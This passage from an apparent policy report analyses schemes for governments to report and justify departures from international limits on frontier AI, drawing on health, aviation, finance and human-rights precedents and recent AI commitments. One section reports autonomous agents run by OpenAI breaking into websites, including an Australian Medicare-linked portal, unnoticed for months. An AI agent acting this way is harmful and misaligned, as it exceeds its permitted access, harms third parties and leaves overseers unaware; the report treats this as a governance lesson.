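Travel restrictions are a harder test than aviation rules, because governments adopt them quickly, under public pressure, and often against WHO's advice. During the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, WHO recommended against restrictions on travel and trade, and 47 states imposed them anyway. *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (Worsnop 2016) argues that governments used the restrictions as political cover, to show voters that they were acting.

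The most detailed count concerns the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. WHO declared an international emergency in August 2014 and advised against general bans on travel. For *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, Rhymer and Speare (2016) searched government websites in March and April 2015, then travel and news sites, and wrote to embassies where the answer was unclear. They found usable information on 187 of the 196 states bound by the health regulations.

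Fifty-eight of the 187 countries, or 31 percent, had exceeded or disregarded the advice. Of these, 43 refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola. Eight required a medical certificate, six imposed quarantine, and one barred citizens of the affected countries but admitted other foreigners who had worked there. Bans were most common in Africa and the Americas, and only one of 53 European states had one. Ten of 55 high-income countries had bans, so poverty does not explain the pattern.

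The true number of departures may have been higher, because the search took place about seven months after the emergency began, when cases were falling and some governments had already relaxed their rules. Rhymer and Speare also relied on machine translation and, for about a quarter of the countries, on travel and news websites. But not all 58 departures were illegal, since Article 43 allows stricter measures that a government can justify.

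Some governments disputed that they had departed from the advice. Australia suspended visa applications from the affected countries and later extended the restrictions to everyone except citizens and permanent residents. It insisted that this was not a travel ban, but Rhymer and Speare classed it as one. Governments can easily avoid a duty to report departures if each decides for itself what counts as a departure.

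#### Reasons for the restrictions

Afghanistan required visitors to have a doctor's certificate that they were free of Ebola. Symptoms can take up to 21 days to appear, and a test may miss the virus until the third day of symptoms, so an infected person could have obtained a valid certificate. Iraq also asked for certificates but exempted holders of diplomatic passports, who could also carry the virus. Outsiders who know the terms of a rule can find flaws like these without secret information.

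In *Canada’s Violation of International Law during the 2014–16 Ebola Outbreak*, Tejpar and Hoffman conclude that Canada's visa restrictions failed the legal test because neither a public health rationale nor scientific evidence justified them. Canada had championed the 2005 revision of the health regulations. One of the main aims of that revision was to discourage excessive barriers, according to *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017).

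#### How many governments told WHO

The study by Rhymer and Speare measures departures, not how many governments notified WHO. Early covid-19 figures come closer to measuring notification. In its situation report of 7 February 2020, WHO counted 72 states that were restricting travel, based on official reports, government statements and the media. Only 23 of them, about a third, had officially reported their measures. Some of the others may still have been within the 48-hour limit for reporting or had rules too mild to require a report. But every state already had a contact point for WHO, and a single ban takes far less work to describe than a whole aviation annex.

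*International border restrictions during COVID-19 as global health security theatre* reports that every state introduced some kind of border measure in the first few months of 2020. A government's criticism of another's restrictions carries little weight when it is imposing its own.

WHO could ask a government to reconsider but could not penalise it. WHO has described peer pressure and public knowledge as the best incentives to follow its advice. Rhymer and Speare consider the lack of a clear negative consequence a weakness of the regulations, since so many governments were evidently not deterred. Publicity might work better if it reached voters. Survey research suggests that fewer people would have supported the covid-19 travel bans if they had known WHO opposed them.

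A public warning can even increase departures. Worsnop argues from data on the 2014 Ebola epidemic that declaring an emergency may provoke more restrictions when governments face no penalty for ignoring WHO. A country that expects such restrictions also has a reason to conceal an outbreak. Reporting it honestly protects other countries, but they respond by closing their borders, which is the penalty for honesty, *c*, in the earlier model of reporting and hiding. Similarly, a report that one country had approved a very large AI training run could lead a rival to speed up its own.

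### The quality of reasons

Companies have been explaining their departures from governance codes under the "comply or explain" rule for decades. *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) examined 245 non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004. Compliance with Britain's governance code rose over the period, but many companies that departed from it gave standard, uninformative explanations.

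The pattern was similar across Europe. RiskMetrics Group and its partners (2009) studied 270 listed companies in 18 EU countries for the European Commission. When companies departed from a recommendation, their explanations were insufficient more than 60 percent of the time.

Nobody in these systems was responsible for rejecting poor explanations. Regulators could check whether a statement existed, but they left shareholders to judge its merits. A shareholder with a small stake gains little from studying a company's reasons for having too few independent directors, and may prefer to sell. Governments have more at stake in one another's AI projects, but a ministry that receives hundreds of routine notices might give them no more attention than shareholders do.

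A good explanation can be a sign of a good departure. Arcot and Bruno's *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* studied the same British companies and found that those departing from the code for genuine reasons performed better than the others, including those that complied in full. Well-run companies may write better explanations, so departing from the code may not be what improved their results. Still, the finding suggests that investors who press every company to comply may lose something, and that fewer departures are not always progress.

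In 2014 the European Commission recommended that a company explaining a departure should describe it, give the reasons for it and say how the company reached the decision. The company should also describe any measure it has taken instead and, if the departure is temporary, say when it will end. These requirements would suit an AI report, but a company can satisfy all of them with bland sentences unless a reader asks for evidence.

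#### Financial supervisors in the EU

European finance has the closest working model for combining a non-binding limit with a binding duty to report and justify departures. The European Banking Authority and its counterparts for insurance and securities markets issue guidelines that national supervisors need not follow. But within two months, each supervisor must say whether it complies or intends to comply, and give its reasons if it does neither. The European body must publish any non-compliance and may decide case by case to publish the reasons. It lists the supervisors' answers in public compliance tables.

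The tables can reveal a real disagreement. After the banking authority issued guidelines on pay in 2015, Britain's two financial regulators said they would follow all of them except the provision that every firm, including small ones, apply the EU's cap on bonuses. They argued that the rules allowed a proportionate approach. Banks and other supervisors could see exactly which provision the regulators rejected.

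These answers are also easier to collect than aviation differences because each question covers one document, the deadline is fixed, and everyone can see a blank row in the table. But "intends to comply" records only a plan, and a supervisor can declare that it complies while applying a guideline loosely. The tables are therefore better evidence that supervisors answer than that their answers are accurate. EU supervisors also meet regularly, share a legal system and expect to work together for years, none of which is true of the United States and China.

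### Emergency suspensions of human rights

Human-rights treaties let governments suspend some rights in an emergency, which lawyers call derogation. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government that derogates must immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which rights it has suspended and why.

In *Emergency and Escape*, Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss (2011) compared records of these notices with records of declared emergencies around the world from 1976 to 2007. Governments were more likely to file where voters could remove them and where courts were strong. Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that a formal notice helps a government at home by giving leaders time and legal cover to restrict liberties during a crisis, and by signaling to voters and judges that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. A dictator who faces neither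 free elections nor independent courts gains little from filing.

A count of notices can therefore mislead. A democracy that reports each suspension of rights may appear to break its promises more often than a government that suspends rights permanently and tells nobody. With AI, the United States might file more departure reports than China because its companies face a free press, courts and congressional committees, even if both countries exceeded the limits equally often. American politicians could then cite the register as proof that the scheme burdened only their own country.

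Domestic courts can also test a government's reasons in a way that other governments seldom do. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain suspended part of its human-rights obligations to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2004 its highest court, then part of the House of Lords, accepted that there was an emergency but ruled that the detentions were disproportionate and discriminatory, since British suspects who posed a similar threat remained free. The court had power over the measure itself, unlike an international AI body, and quashed the order suspending the obligations. Parliament then replaced detention with restrictions that applied to citizens as well.

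### What separates good reporting from bad

A lack of administrative capacity explains much of the failure to report in aviation. According to ICAO, almost 65 percent of states lacked proper arrangements for recruiting and keeping enough qualified staff in their aviation authorities, and trained experts often leave for better pay in the industry. An AI office would face the same competition from the companies it supervised. Lack of capacity explains less of the failure in health, where wealthy governments ignored the advice and the notice they had to send was short.

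Audits probably improve reporting. The share of states without a working system for notifying differences fell between two rounds of ICAO audits, but electronic filing spread in the same years, and there was no unaudited group for comparison. Unlike ICAO, WHO has no compulsory audit of whether states send the reports that Article 43 requires.

Governments may also answer more readily when not answering would hurt their own citizens. Travellers with outdated passports risked trouble at foreign borders, which may partly explain the high response to ICAO's passport letter. Another possible explanation is that the question was simple, and Thaker's figures don't show how much each factor mattered.

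Publicity works only if the information arrives in time to be useful. The ICAO Council expected that greater openness would make states more responsible about reporting, but it also asked for a way to prevent misuse of the information. Urgency makes states less responsible about reporting, because a minister who closes a border overnight decides first, finds the reasons later and uses the report to defend a settled policy. Governments have more time to make decisions about training runs, although one that learns of a rival's breakthrough may feel as hurried as a health minister in an epidemic.

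### What carries over to frontier AI

An AI scheme would have some advantages over aviation. ICAO needs reports from 193 governments on thousands of provisions, whereas most departures from AI limits would come from the few countries that host frontier developers. The United States and China could both afford a competent reporting office, so neither could plausibly blame a shortage of trained staff if it failed to report a large training run. Other governments would therefore learn more from its silence than they do from a missing aviation report.

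The experience with ICAO's letters also suggests that questions should be narrow. An AI body could ask each government every six months whether any developer on its territory had exceeded 10²⁷ FLOP, and require an answer even if it was no. ICAO already asks states to say so explicitly when they intend to comply, for much the same reason. If an answer were required, a government with something to hide would have to make a false statement, which is riskier than staying silent. Questions about internal deployment would be harder to answer with a yes or no.

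Secrecy would be a greater obstacle to reporting on frontier AI than it is for most aviation rules. The checklists that states complete for ICAO's safety audits cover 18 of the 19 annexes, all but the one on protecting aircraft from attack, and ICAO posts its most serious security findings on a restricted portal. Reports on frontier AI would often be more like reports on aviation security than reports on pilots' licences, especially if a model had military uses.

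The older cases also provide little evidence about departures that would greatly benefit a government. A country rarely gains much by concealing that its pilots have less frequent medical checks. A travel ban may win votes, but airlines and passengers learn of it immediately, so other governments can count it even without a report. A secret training run might bring a lasting strategic advantage without affecting anyone who would reveal it. Governments have therefore reported poorly even where they had less to gain from silence and less chance of keeping a secret than they would with AI.

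All of these datasets also have a selection problem. ICAO chooses which countries to audit partly based on risk. Researchers who study company explanations see only the departures that companies disclose, and human-rights notices come only from governments that joined a treaty and chose to use its procedure. In an AI register, the departures that governments didn't report would probably differ from the ones they did.

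Suppose governments make 40 departures and report 20, of which 18 have good reasons. Someone reading the register would conclude that 90 percent of departures were justified. If only 4 of the 20 unreported departures had good reasons, the true figure would be 22 out of 40, or 55 percent. Examining the reported cases more closely would not correct the error, because the other 20 are not in the register.

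## What existing AI commitments show

No AI agreement combines a recommended limit with a duty to report and justify departures, but several contain something close to one of those parts. Three questions help in judging them: was there a limit clear enough for outsiders to recognise a departure, did whoever departed from it report this, and did they give reasons that someone else examined?

Most of these instruments concern incidents or general disclosure, so they only partly test the design. A government that quickly shares news of an accident might still refuse to explain a training run it had approved. Article 52 of the EU AI Act is closer to the design, but it binds companies rather than governments and sets no limit to depart from.

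| Instrument | Who takes part | Clear limit? | Duty to report a departure? | Do outsiders examine the reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies | Each company sets its own | No specific duty | Only informally |
| Hiroshima Process reporting framework (2025) | Companies and other AI developers | No | No; they describe their practices | No formal examination |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Six American companies | No | No | An outside auditor looks at company controls |
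| US-China channel (agreed September 2026) | Two governments | No | No; it concerns incidents | Not settled |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Nine governments and nine companies | No shared limit | No; it concerns incidents and test results | No body has this task |

### What companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had negotiated. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough, according to a British government announcement that Longterm Wiki reproduces. They also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would say what level of risk the company considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level.

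It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the original sixteen, and twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR had counted the same number in March.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the other eight. Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices.

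The organisers of the Paris summit left follow-up on the Seoul promises out of the programme, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute. France had planned a much broader event than the two earlier summits, which had concentrated on safety. Paris was the natural occasion to ask the companies that had missed the deadline for an explanation. Without that follow-up, they had no obvious place to give their reasons, and no other participant was responsible for asking for them.

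The twelve published policies vary in content. The table gives METR's count of some of the main elements in December 2025.

| Element | Policies that include it | Companies whose policies do not |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
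| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three elements that would make the central Seoul promise workable: capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development. These six companies made up half of those with a policy but only 30 percent of the signatories.

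Even among these six, outsiders would find it hard to say when two companies had reached the same limit. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives meaningful help to people with basic technical training who want to create known threats. Microsoft counts giving an existing expert useful help with a known threat as "medium" risk. Google DeepMind asks whether a model would help actors with low to medium resources cause additional harm on a severe scale. A model could cross one of these thresholds but not another.

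Some companies' commitments are also worded more loosely than others. Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". An outsider could accuse Meta of departing from its policy if it continued development in that situation, but would have little basis for accusing xAI of a departure if it did not use its thresholds and procedures.

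An international body could avoid part of this problem by writing one definition for everybody, but it would still have to choose a threshold that current models had not passed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, requires companies that sign it to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, so outsiders always have a threshold to watch.

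METR's count covers what companies wrote, not whether they did it. A study of earlier promises came closer to measuring conduct. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on matters such as security testing and protecting model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

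OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence. A company with excellent security might say nothing about it for fear of helping thieves, and would score the same as a company with none.

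The low scores are therefore better evidence of poor disclosure than of broken promises. For a notify-and-justify scheme, the difference matters less than it might seem, because other governments, like the researchers, could not give a country credit for safeguards they didn't know about. A confidential annex would help most with security.

### Anthropic drops a pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic openly changed a limit it had set for itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous model. Version 3.0 removed that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

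Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the less careful ones would set the pace, and the result could be more dangerous than if nobody had stopped. The company in effect replaced much of the limit with disclosure, rebuilding its policy around published safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular Risk Reports on its models.

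The change does well on two of the three questions. The old pledge was clear enough for outsiders to notice its removal, and Anthropic announced the change and gave an argument that others could dispute. The company also acted within its own rules, since all twelve policies in METR's survey provide for updates. Supporters of soft limits could reasonably point out that a secret change would have been much worse.

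The criticism is about what remains of the limit. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its account *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). That title may be too sweeping, since Anthropic could still pause if it were far enough ahead. But only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all its competitors. If two developers were level and both followed Anthropic's new rule, neither would have to pause, however dangerous their models became. It would work better for each to pledge to pause if the other did, because each could then stop without falling behind.

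The new condition is also hard for outsiders to check. They would need to know how large a lead counts as significant and how Anthropic's unreleased models compare with those of its rivals, but nobody outside the company has a right to this information. No other developer has promised to respond if Anthropic holds back, though Amodei's later proposal that companies agree on common limits would address this.

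Governments could easily use the same argument, so the invented guidance for Country A requires a government to say what it would do if its rival held back. Anthropic's policy partly explains what the company would do in that situation.

A company that writes its own limit can rewrite it instead of departing from it. If Anthropic had kept its pledge and then continued without adequate safeguards, critics could have counted a departure. After the rewrite, the same conduct might comply with the policy. A government could not change an international body's guidance on its own, so any departure would stay on the register even if the government had good reasons for it.

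Frequent revision makes the comparison harder still. METR's *Published company policies* lists versions 3.1 and 3.2 of Anthropic's policy in April 2026, version 3.3 in May, and a later version 3.4. A reader judging a decision the company made in March would need to use version 3.0 rather than any of the four later versions. METR keeps the old texts available. An international register would need to do the same, and also record which version of the guidance was in force when a developer began each run.

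California's Senate Bill 53 has turned part of this voluntary practice into law. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that includes how it defines its thresholds, and must comply with it. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is close to a notify-and-justify rule, except that the company reports changes to its own limits rather than departures from limits set by others.

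The law largely lets the developer decide how strict the limit is. A company must comply with the framework it publishes, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer noncommittal wording. A firm promise to stop may look riskier to them than a promise to consider stopping. The requirement to justify a material change discourages a company from weakening a strict framework later, but it doesn't make a company tighten one that was loose from the start.

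### The Hiroshima Process questionnaire

The Hiroshima Process has the most regular system of voluntary reporting on advanced AI. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began the process in 2023 and adopted a code of conduct for developers that October. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that works on economic policy, opened a framework for developers to report how they apply the code.

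Developers fill in the reports themselves, and governments have no duty to answer for them. The questionnaire covers how an organisation identifies and manages risks, protects its systems, governs its work, deals with incidents and tells people that content came from AI. It also covers safety research and work on wider social benefits. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, and the OECD published their answers.

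Asking companies the same questions makes them easier to compare than reading separate policies written in different terms. But the code contains no compute threshold or agreed capability level, so a developer never reaches a point where it must admit a departure. A company can describe a careful testing process in general terms without saying whether it released a particular model before testing was complete. The OECD also does not audit the answers against company records.

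A few more questions would bring the framework much closer to a notify-and-justify rule. The framework could ask each developer whether it had trained or deployed a model in the past year contrary to its own published policy and, if so, require the facts and reasons. This would not need agreement on a common limit, because each developer would be answering about its own policy. However, it would reward developers with vague policies, because they would have fewer departures to declare. Governments could correct for this by publishing each developer's answers beside its policy.

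Even then, the evidence would come from companies that volunteered, and those with embarrassing answers could stay out. The G7 also does not include China. The framework offers useful experience in writing questions and publishing replies, but little evidence of whether a government would report conduct that its rivals might use against it.

### The Paris Call

In the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, governments and companies joined the same text. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

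Early press counts were different. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies. That count left out Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, and included the company Sakana AI. The declaration is still open to new endorsements (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*), so the list may change again. The United States and China are not on it, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

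Many of the largest developers are also missing from the Dutch list. Of the twelve companies with published safety policies in METR's survey, it includes only Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google and Meta did not sign. Mistral signed, but according to METR's list it had not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

The first of the signatories' three broad commitments is to develop a common framework for evaluating and managing the risks of frontier models. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and in a public repository that they would set up. This is one of the more useful promises in the text, because a government explaining a training run could then cite results that other countries knew how to interpret.

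The second commitment concerns responsibility. Developers commit to disclosing the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and having mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Covering internal use is valuable, but the duty to have a shutdown mechanism doesn't limit when a developer may leave a model running.

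Under the third heading, the signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning, but the detail is weaker. They "recognize the value" of agreeing how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline, name no recipient and do not define a serious incident. A signatory that took a month to warn the others could plausibly say that it had kept its commitment.

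Policymakers promise secure and confidential channels for employees and others to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. These channels could help expose departures that a government or company would rather not report, since an engineer may know that a developer has exceeded a limit before any regulator does. The protection would depend on national law and would be hardest to provide for projects kept secret for military reasons.

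CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc, who also notes the absence of shared risk limits. In *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, a newsletter that predates the declaration, CeSIA called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to set common red lines and verify compliance. It argued that voluntary principles are bound to be abandoned, circumvented or ignored. Anthropic's change of policy fits the description of abandonment, although the company would say that it had replaced one voluntary approach with another.

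Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre on law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content, but that it would never work without regulators and people to do the follow-up. His point also applies to a notify-and-justify rule. Even if the limit is advisory, somebody has to collect the reports, notice which are missing and question weak explanations.

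Defenders of the Paris Call can answer that it is only weeks old and that governments could add these details later. Some of the companies involved also seem ready to go further. By 1 December, OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for limits on superintelligent AI (Euronews, *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI*, 2026). Companies and governments could eventually use the declaration to state such limits, but its current signatories have not agreed to do so.

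### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence, his preferred term for AI. The accord included four companies that later stayed out of the Paris Call. Under it, the companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

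NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord is not legally enforceable, sets no common threshold for training or deployment, and does not require companies to tell foreign governments anything.

The outside auditor is nevertheless something the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima questionnaire lack. An auditor can check internal records to see whether a company followed its own procedures, which is a stronger test than reading its public statements. How useful this is to anyone else depends on who sees the findings. If only the board does, the company may learn of a departure and correct it without the public or other governments hearing about it. If the auditor publishes a summary, outsiders could at least ask about any procedure the company had failed to follow.

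An auditor also needs a clear standard to find that a company has fallen short. Suppose a company's policy requires outside tests before engineers use a new model. The auditor can look for the test report and compare its date with the first day of use. If the policy requires only "appropriate testing", the auditor may have to accept the company's own view of what was appropriate. The accord does not set limits itself, but it could support limits that companies or governments set elsewhere.

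### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry described the same two outcomes. The visible disagreement was over vocabulary. The American statement used "super intelligence", while the Chinese one used only "AI".

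Neither statement explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the kind of notification each government would give the other was also unclear. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

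These events would call for different rules. A government has reason to report an intrusion quickly if it fears that the other side will mistake an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, gives the example of AI agents entering sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Each government would want to assure the other that it had not ordered the intrusion. A government whose best model had just been stolen might prefer to say nothing, especially if it suspected the country it would be reporting to.

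At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the leaders announced no major breakthrough. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but the United States had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The two governments have publicly agreed that there should be a channel and a dialogue, but they have not published a definition of an incident, a deadline for sending a message or a list of what a message should contain.

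Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would help them prepare for departure reports, because each government would learn what the other's test results meant, but it would not require either to explain why it had allowed a particular run. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The agreement on incidents is therefore weak evidence that he would accept even an advisory limit.

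It does show that the two governments are willing to talk about AI safety during a serious dispute over chips. But they might exchange messages about incidents for years without agreeing to departure reports, which would reveal their plans to a competitor.

### How long the news took to reach Australia

A case from 2026 gives some idea of how slowly information about an AI incident can travel. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's autonomous agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal connected with Medicare, the country's public health-insurance scheme. The agents gained access in June, OpenAI became aware of it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September.

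Only the months of the first two dates are known, so the total delay was between 72 and 101 days. OpenAI took at least one month, and possibly three, to learn what its agents had done. Australia learned of it between 10 and 40 days later.

A reporting deadline would have affected only the second part. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. OpenAI's warning on 10 September would have met that deadline if the company had discovered the incident at the end of August, but would have been more than three weeks late if it had done so at the beginning of August. But the California report goes to a state office, which has no general duty to inform the Australian government. The law also defines these incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the breach of a portal might not qualify.

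If the rule required reporting through governments, the developer would tell the US government, which would decide whether and when to tell Australia. That is acceptable for a planned training run. For an intrusion, the extra step could delay the people who need to fix the vulnerability, so the developer should tell them directly and inform the governments at the same time.

One incident cannot establish how long such delays usually are. The Medicare case also differs from a deliberate departure, because a company that plans to exceed a compute limit knows this before the run starts. The incident is closer to a breach of a limit on internal deployment or on what agents may do, which the developer may not notice for weeks. To shorten the delay before developers notice, guidance would have to ask them to record what their agents do and check the records promptly. A company running very large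 numbers of agents could not do this with human staff alone.

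## Whether departures from AI limits can be observed

A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs a data centre big enough to show up in satellite images, so a government would struggle to hide the building. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell what the computers inside are doing, and harder still to notice that a company is using an unreleased model for its own work. The probability of discovery, *p* in the earlier model of reporting and hiding, therefore varies widely between kinds of departure.

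Whether a departure can be observed also depends on which government is looking. A home government can order companies and cloud providers to hand over their records. Other governments can rely only on what they can see from abroad, what insiders tell them and what the home government lets them check.

### How big a run at the limit would be

The H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, has a maximum speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Allowing for the time chips spend waiting for data, suppose each does 40 percent of the work it could do at full speed. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP then takes

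10²⁷ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds,

or about 29 million chip-days. With 300,000 chips, it would last about 96 days. Country A's chips in the earlier example were faster, since each sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP/s even after allowing for waiting time.

An H100 can draw 700 watts, so 300,000 can draw 210 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 to cover the processors, switches and storage around the chips, which brings the computing equipment to about 382 MW. Cooling and other overheads added an average of 14 percent at specialised AI sites in 2023, which would make the total about 436 MW. The run would use roughly 1,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity over 96 days.

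Several existing sites could supply that much power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates 1,037 MW of computing equipment in November at the largest known site, Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle. Colossus 2 has 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene has 824 MW, about the average electricity demand of the city of San Diego. The run would use a little over a third of New Carlisle's capacity.

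Sites of this size are also becoming more common. According to Epoch AI, the largest single site in June 2025 had a capacity equal to 300,000 H100s, and the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A site with New Carlisle's power that used only H100s would have about 814,000 of them and could finish the run in 36 days. An outsider who found such a site would learn only that somebody could have exceeded the limit.

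A Chinese training run might need a more conspicuous site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s and 170 MW of equipment. At that ratio, the equivalent of 300,000 H100s would need about 630 MW. Horinger alone would take almost a year to do a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. These comparisons are approximate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that an "H100-equivalent" measures a chip's maximum speed at low-precision arithmetic, which may differ from its speed in training.

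How hard it is to hide a run depends heavily on where the body sets the limit. The table shows, under the same assumptions, how long different numbers of H100s would take to reach four possible limits.

| Limit (FLOP) | 300,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 96 days | 289 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10²⁶ | 10 days | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
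| 10²⁵ | 1 day | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10²⁴ | 2 hours | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements with strict limits on training compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the lowest limit in a month.

### What outsiders can see

#### Chip sales

Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on a few manufacturers. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory they use. Outsiders can therefore estimate production fairly well, and company accounts and sales records show where many of the chips went.

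Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million untraced. If all of those were comparable to H100s and sat in one place, they could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days, so sales records alone can't rule out a hidden run.

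Knowing who owns an AI chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covered only 15 percent of AI chips, though it deliberately left out smaller sites. A chip's location also does not show who is using it, because many companies rent capacity remotely, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user.

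When a developer in one country rents chips in another, each government could assume that the other will report the run, so the run might go unreported. If the guidance asked both to report, other governments could compare the two accounts and more easily notice if one was missing.

#### Satellite images

AI data centres give off so much heat that they need large cooling equipment outside the building. Epoch AI's researchers identify the type of cooling in satellite images and count the units and their fans to estimate a site's power, according to TechSpot. They also use building permits and company announcements.

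Satellite images work well for finding big data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Joshua Clymer's test of a program that looks for data centres in these images. The program found every data centre in the sample above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

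Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Training at a hidden site would be slow, since a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 289 days on 100,000 chips and almost eight years on 10,000. If the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP, however, a hidden site of 10,000 chips could reach it in a month. The 10,000-chip figure is based on one study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

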